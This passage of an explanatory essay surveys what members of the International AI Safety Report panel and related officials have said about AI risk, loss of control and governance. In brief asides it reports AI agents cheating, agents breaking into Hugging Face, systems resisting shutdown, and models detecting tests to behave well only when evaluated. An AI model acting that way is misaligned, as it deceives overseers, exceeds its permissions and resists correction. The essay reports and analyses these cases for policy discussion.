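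He proposed a largely technical remedy. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a part that learns from data with a part that holds explicit, formalised knowledge about the world. In principle, the second part can catch some of the first part's mistakes. For example, it could check a model's statements about medicines against a formal record of which drugs are dangerous together. This approach suits hallucination, where a system states falsehoods fluently. It is less clear that it would help with the agents that cheated in summer 2026, because they did not cheat for lack of facts.

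DFKI also argued that developers must start working on safety during training, for instance by using better data, and then monitor the system in use. Its researchers study when a person can usefully intervene in a running system. They have also found that a language model's answers to safety-critical questions differ significantly between languages, so a developer who tests a model only in English could miss failures in German.

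Krüger has long wanted regulation that leaves room for industry. Visser (2022), in *Antonio Krüger*, reported Krüger's view that the EU's planned AI law could make Europe a pioneer, under a headline warning that regulation must not stifle innovation. In January 2025, Krüger said that Germany and Europe should invest more in safety technology and not rely only on regulation to contain risks.

A year later, in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), which appeared on the same day as the report's second full edition, he also called for a German AI safety institute to follow the technology and advise the federal government. He said Germany was a step behind other major AI nations. "What we don't have yet is an airbag for AI," he said, meaning a reliable mechanism that protects people before major damage occurs. He expected research to help, but only if the EU backed its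 talk of AI sovereignty with funding.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute, four months after Krüger asked for one. His call may have helped, but Germany had already promised to do this in the 2024 Seoul Declaration's statement of intent, as *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains. I found no forecast by Krüger of when AI will reach human level.

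### India's guidelines, system technologies and machine scientists

Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee and a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines. India's electronics and IT ministry published them in November 2025, while he was on the panel. The committee advised against a separate AI law for now. It preferred to apply existing law on matters such as data protection and consumer rights, fill gaps where they appear, and encourage voluntary measures by companies. One of its seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. But the committee included loss of control among the risks of AI, and it gave India's AI Safety Institute a role in testing and research.

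It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, so that officials could base their judgements on harms that have happened in India. This should work well for fraud, discrimination or faulty medical advice, where there will be many cases to learn from, but less well for the danger Bengio describes, because the first serious case might be irreversible. A committee's text is a compromise, and this one doesn't show how likely Ravindran himself thinks extinction is.

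Before the panel existed, Haroon Sheikh, the Dutch nominee, set out his view of AI in *Mission AI*, which he wrote with Corien Prins and Erik Schrijvers for the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy. The council published the Dutch original in 2021. They call AI a "system technology", like the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Such a technology spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving, and leads to inventions that nobody foresaw. Societies take decades to adapt to it, and they can't identify and regulate all its effects at the start.

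Sheikh and his co-authors therefore gave governments five continuing tasks: clear away inflated hopes and fears about AI, help organisations make it work, involve the people it affects, regulate it, and decide how the country should position itself internationally. On this view, the state has to keep governing AI for a generation, and a single law or a six-month pause would not be enough.

The comparison with electricity is useful for thinking about adoption but much less so for loss of control, because electricity doesn't pursue goals or try to avoid detection. The three published their account a year before ChatGPT was released, when today's kind of AI agents did not exist, so it would be unfair to read it as a rejection of Bengio's argument.

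In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, Japan's nominee and Sony Group's chief technology officer, proposed building an AI system that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Many people who fear rapid AI progress would regard such a system as a turning point. He developed the idea in a 2021 paper, *Nobel Turing Challenge*, with 2050 as the target date. Both proposals came before the panel. The system would be highly autonomous, generating enormous numbers of hypotheses, testing them, and using the results to choose what to try next. Its work should be as good as that of the best human scientists. Kitano thought it might even practise a different kind of science, free of the limits of human attention and of the social habits of research.

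Kitano set 2050 as a goal for researchers, not as a forecast for human-level AI. Still, he plainly thought machines could do top-level science within a few decades, and he welcomed that. He wants a machine that runs the whole process of discovery, whereas Bengio's "Scientist AI" would leave action to others. A system like Kitano's could cure diseases sooner, and if people used it for AI research, it could also drive the dramatic acceleration that the 2026 edition considers plausible.

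Two other members wrote books that touch on these questions before they joined the panel. Liming Zhu, who held Australia's seat for the 2026 edition, co-wrote *Responsible AI* (2023), a guide to turning broad ethical principles into engineering and management practices. José Ramón López Portillo of Mexico published *La gran transición* (2018), on the challenges and opportunities of exponential technological change. Neither book is about extinction, and writing one doesn't show what Zhu or López Portillo thinks about that risk.

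The same caution applies to Kyoung Mu Lee, a South Korean computer vision specialist, and to Bronwyn Fox, Hammam Riza, Dominic Ligot, André de Carvalho, Raquel Pezoa, Oleksii Molchanovskyi and Andrea Monti. The posts they hold are no reason to group them with either Bengio or Oliver. Anyone who wants to learn their views would have to go through what they have said in their own countries and languages.

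## What government and international officials on the panel have said

About half the panel's members work for governments or international bodies. When one of these officials criticises a pause, the criticism could reflect a minister's policy, a diplomatic compromise or a private conviction, whereas Nuria Oliver speaks for herself when she makes the same criticism.

The setting is usually the best guide to whether an official is giving a government's position or a personal view. A speech from a country's seat at the UN Security Council is that government's position, whoever reads it out, and so is a law or a ministry's guidance. An article that an official wrote before taking office or after leaving it is personal. Interviews are harder to classify, because an envoy who says "my worry is" has chosen the emphasis himself but will rarely contradict his employer in public. His own opinion is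 clearest when he goes further than his institution has, or not as far.

It is also unclear whether the panel's members speak for the countries and organisations that nominated them. Bengio and colleagues call them "representatives", which could mean only that those bodies chose them.

### Amandeep Singh Gill and the order of worries

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee, is a former Indian diplomat who spent decades in arms control and is now the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies. He has given many interviews in official settings, but their emphasis is fairly consistent and seems to be his own.

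Gill spoke most directly about AI takeover in NDTV's *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*, an interview before India's February 2026 AI summit. "My worry really is not about robots taking over humanity," he said. He worried more that people would lose touch with each other, with themselves and with real problems such as climate change. The reporter wrote that Gill dismissed takeover as science fiction, at least for now, but his quoted answer, "I hope not", was much weaker than that.

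Gill doesn't rule out extreme outcomes. In a lecture in Delhi that February, reported in ThePrint's *AI both 'idiot' and 'savant', can replace human experts with virtual workers* (2026), he listed superintelligence among the unknowns, along with weakening social bonds, mental decline from dependence on AI, and models whose behaviour nobody can explain. He gave no date for superintelligence, but said that AI could handle real tasks alone for ten minutes a year earlier, could now manage hours, and would soon manage days or weeks. He also described the technology as statistical tricks without real understanding, which he said was why it makes silly mistakes. Yi Zeng also says AI lacks real understanding, but he sees this as a way it could lead to extinction.

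In May 2026 he told a Seattle conference that AI was a "relatively minor risk" for now but could become a systemic one, according to GeekWire (2026). He said it might soon get past cybersecurity defences, speed up armed conflict, and flood people with fakes until they no longer shared a sense of the facts. He feared that militaries would climb "escalation ladders that we cannot control". Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which supports his warning about cybersecurity and makes "relatively minor" look dated, though he may have changed his mind since.

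Gill talks much more about unequal access. When Peltz (2023), in *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, asked him about poorer countries being left behind, he said he wanted to get beyond "promise and peril", which tends to occupy people who already have the means to build AI, and make access to opportunity just as prominent. He feared that people would be deluded about what AI can do and that a few companies would gain so much power that they would subvert democracy, but he still called himself very optimistic overall. In BMZ Digital's *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, he named digital inequality, geopolitical tensions and the concentration of AI power as the most pressing technology challenges.

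In Delhi he said that in the previous year all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while one middling Chinese university had 1,200 and Meta had 600,000. He was promoting a $3 billion fund, proposed by the Secretary-General, to give 80 to 90 countries computing power, data, training and policy advice. He also praised the Indian summit for widening the discussion "from extreme risk to impact".

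These remarks suggest that he worries much more about unequal access and concentrated power than about AI takeover. This is an inference from the subjects he keeps returning to, since he hasn't published a ranking. He doesn't think one concern excludes the other. In an interview excerpted in Telecom Live's *Global AI race should not create a risk to humanity*, he warned against a race to the bottom that overlooks governance or risks to humanity.

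The fund itself would add little to the danger Bengio describes, because it would help countries adapt open models rather than build frontier ones. Bengio's and Gill's concerns conflict more over how many companies can build the most powerful systems. Having only a handful makes it easier for governments to license and inspect them, but Gill sees that concentration as a large part of the problem. Spreading the ability to build frontier AI would reduce the concentration but make the danger Bengio describes harder to police. Gill hasn't proposed spreading it that far, and Bengio also counts concentrated power among the risks, so they may disagree less in practice than their emphasis suggests.

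### Gill on treaties, and the UN's position

Gill's work on nuclear weapons has made him wary of waiting for a crisis and of expecting a treaty. In TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill* (July 2024), he said that governments missed a chance to prevent an arms race at talks in London in the mid-1950s, and took the danger seriously only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thought there was little time to avoid something similar with AI. He wanted a mix of binding and voluntary rules because binding ones are now hard to negotiate, but he conceded that purely voluntary commitments widen the accountability gap.

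He had been similarly cautious about an international AI watchdog. In Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*, he called the need to deal with the risks urgent, but the UN's view was that states must first agree on general policy. He told NDTV that the world wasn't ready for an AI equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Seattle he called AI governance a "sovereign decision" for each country. The only ban he firmly supports, on weapons that decide whom to kill without any human involvement, is also the UN's official position.

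His employer, the UN, has since asked for more. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at a special AI safety summit in Barbados. The country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. He wanted the makers of these systems held to account as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are. The article also reported his warning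 that linking AI to the command of nuclear weapons is "a recipe for catastrophe".

All this is the UN's position, and Gill's job is to help carry it out, so it doesn't show that he now thinks a treaty is achievable. A framework could be much looser than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which case he and Guterres would not disagree.

### The UN's scientific panel

Gill has probably influenced the AI debate most through a second panel, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In 2023 he joined the 39-member advisory body that proposed it. He argued for it in the TIME interview, saying that governments need regular "software reboots" of their understanding because the technology changes so fast. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Guterres then proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February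 2026. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Report's panel, is also a member.

Gill now coordinates the new panel's secretariat. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat supports the panel but doesn't direct the science, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. The members serve in a personal capacity, so their conclusions are not Gill's or the UN's.

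Some outside experts wanted a different design. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) recommended two separate reports. Member states would help write a broad UN report, much as governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Independent scientists outside the UN would quickly produce a narrower one on advanced AI. They feared a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on risk and still fail to win political support. Gill presents the UN panel as modelled on the IPCC, but it lacks the government approval process that makes the IPCC both slow and authoritative.

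The fear about dilution looks wrong so far. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel added that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late. It found no guarantee that increasingly capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). Rudaw reported that the panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

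These findings are compatible with the conclusion in the February edition of the Report that current systems lack the capabilities to bring about loss of control. Today's systems could be too weak to escape even if nobody can promise that later ones will be. Still, the body Gill helped to create as an "early warning system" has warned more strongly about loss of control than Gill has.

Some of its members object to apocalyptic rhetoric. In September 2026 a reporter asked several members about a former Anthropic employee's statement that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI either as the end of everything or as nothing much. Bengio also wanted a rational global discussion and asked people to separate what scientists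 know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). He objected to the tone of the debate but still wanted it to cover how severe the risks are.

The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess the autonomous weapons and runaway escalation that alarm Gill.

### Juha Heikkilä and the EU's rules on systemic risk

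Juha Heikkilä, the EU's nominee, advises the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The EU states its position in its AI Act, which is unusual in requiring companies to check for loss of control.

The Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. The law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer can contest that, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking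 them), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how a company can comply. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and should not release a model that exceeds it. Meta refused to sign the code. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it.

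The term "systemic risk" can confuse people who read both the Act and the Report. The Report's 2026 edition uses "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and human autonomy, and puts loss of control under "malfunctions". When Gill says AI could become a systemic risk, he seems to mean only that the harm would be widespread.

European lawmakers required companies to look for loss of control without having to decide how likely it is. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both support that requirement, so the law is weak evidence of what any one official believes. Heikkilä's job ties him to the Act, but his own estimate of the danger can't be inferred from it.

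### Saif M. Khan, Abby Warren and two American positions

Saif M. Khan was the American nominee until January 2025, while he worked at the Department of Commerce. His personal views are easiest to find in what he published before entering government, when he worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. In *AI Chips* (2020), he and Alexander Mann argued that developing advanced AI at a reasonable cost requires specialised, state-of-the-art chips, and that the United States and its allies dominate the supply chain for them. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), he recommended that the US and its allies restrict exports of the equipment used to make advanced chips, to keep China dependent on them.

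The argument is about national security. Khan wanted democracies to keep their lead, not to slow AI as a whole. Chip controls also appeal to people who fear loss of control, because governments can count and track chips much more easily than software, so you can't tell from someone's support for the policy which danger they have in mind. The export controls that Commerce issued while Khan worked there are the department's position, even where they resemble his papers, while anything he has written since he left is his own.

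Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, held the seat by July 2025, under a new administration. That September the American delegate told the Security Council that the US would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*. No other official statement in this section rejects the subject so plainly. But it was a statement of the government's position on existential risk, which Warren, as a deputy general counsel, doesn't set.

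The speech also shows how quickly the opportunity Gill described shrank. In 2024 he was hopeful because the United States and China had each supported the other's UN resolution on AI.

### Denise Wong and Singapore's tests

Denise Wong, Singapore's nominee, is an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The agency prefers testing to broad AI legislation. In 2022 it helped launch AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies use to check their systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, tests large language models, partly by trying to make them misbehave. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired specialist testers with organisations already using generative AI.

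Companies can start testing long before legislators agree on a law, and officials can learn from the results which rules would be useful. Testing suits problems like a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass, and the 2026 edition reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

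Singapore has also worked on that harder problem. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio was one of the authors, and contributors came from American and Chinese institutions. The *Singapore Consensus* sorts the research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after release, for example by monitoring them and keeping the ability to intervene. The contributors looked for work that rivals would have reason to share, since a competitor's accident can hurt everyone.

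The consensus is about what to study. The contributors didn't try to agree on a probability of extinction, a date for superintelligence or a set of laws, and they would probably have failed. Singapore's government evidently thinks control is a serious research problem. Wong's work on testing fits that position, but it doesn't show how worried she is.

### The science advisers of Britain and Canada

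Chris Johnson, the UK's nominee since January 2025, is chief scientific adviser to the country's science and technology department. As an academic, he studied how safety-critical systems fail, and in 2003 he published a handbook on reporting accidents and near misses. This work, which is his own rather than the government's, covers fields such as aviation and healthcare and contains no forecast about AI. It is still relevant to AI because Guterres asked in Barbados for more openness about serious AI incidents and near misses.

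The British government has expressed both alarm and enthusiasm about AI. In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives, and that the only way forward was resilience. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote mostly about trust, adoption and prosperity. The department's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and provides part of the Report's secretariat. Johnson therefore advises a department that both pays for research on catastrophic risk and promotes the technology.

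Angela McLean, who held the British seat in 2024, was the government's chief scientific adviser. In October 2023, her office's paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI* concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems that were misaligned or poorly controlled. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely. The paper is an official assessment and doesn't state which group of experts McLean found more convincing.

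Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science advisor, has a similar role. She advises ministers on science and on keeping government research open to the public, but doesn't set AI policy. Canada's government created an AI safety institute in 2024 and helped to fund Bengio's LawZero in 2026. Few governments have spent so much on one researcher's approach to preventing loss of control of AI. Ministers made that funding decision, and it doesn't show that Nemer recommended it or shares Bengio's fears.

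### Job titles and silence

The remaining officials' posts and countries are not enough to establish their own views. Ziv Katzir runs Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, but this doesn't show that growth is his main concern. African leaders often raise access to AI, but Crystal Rugege of Rwanda, Olubunmi Ajala of Nigeria, and Mary Kerema and Nusu Mwamanzi of Kenya may not share their emphasis. At the Security Council in 2025, the president of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for new technology. Neither man spoke for Rwanda, Nigeria or Kenya, or for the people those countries nominated to the panel.

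Governments' actions are slightly better evidence, though only of official priorities. Kenya backs a network of centres for building AI capacity, and Gill mentioned meetings between Kenya and Saudi Arabia as part of the same effort. While Guillaume Avrin was France's national AI coordinator, the country's delegate told the Security Council that AI was the major technological revolution of the century and must serve peace and the common good. The OECD, represented on the panel by Jerry Sheehan and then Audrey Plonk, supplied the 2026 edition's four scenarios for AI progress. These cover a wide range, so the OECD hasn't committed itself to one end of it.

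None of this shows what those officials think about extinction. It also doesn't show the views of Christian Busch of Switzerland, Gill Jolly of New Zealand, Fahad Albalawi of Saudi Arabia, Marwan Alserkal and Noora AlMalek of the UAE, or Ahmet Halit Hatip of Türkiye. Finding out would require searching ministry speeches, parliamentary records and local newspapers in several languages.

Even if such a search found nothing, officials could be silent for too many reasons to infer their views. A civil servant may need permission to speak, or may give frank advice in private. Superintelligence may also fall outside an official's job, as it may for Hatip, who handles EU and foreign relations for Türkiye's industry ministry. An official who fears catastrophe may not want to take a position before a minister does, and one who thinks the fear is absurd may keep quiet because the government has endorsed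 the Report.
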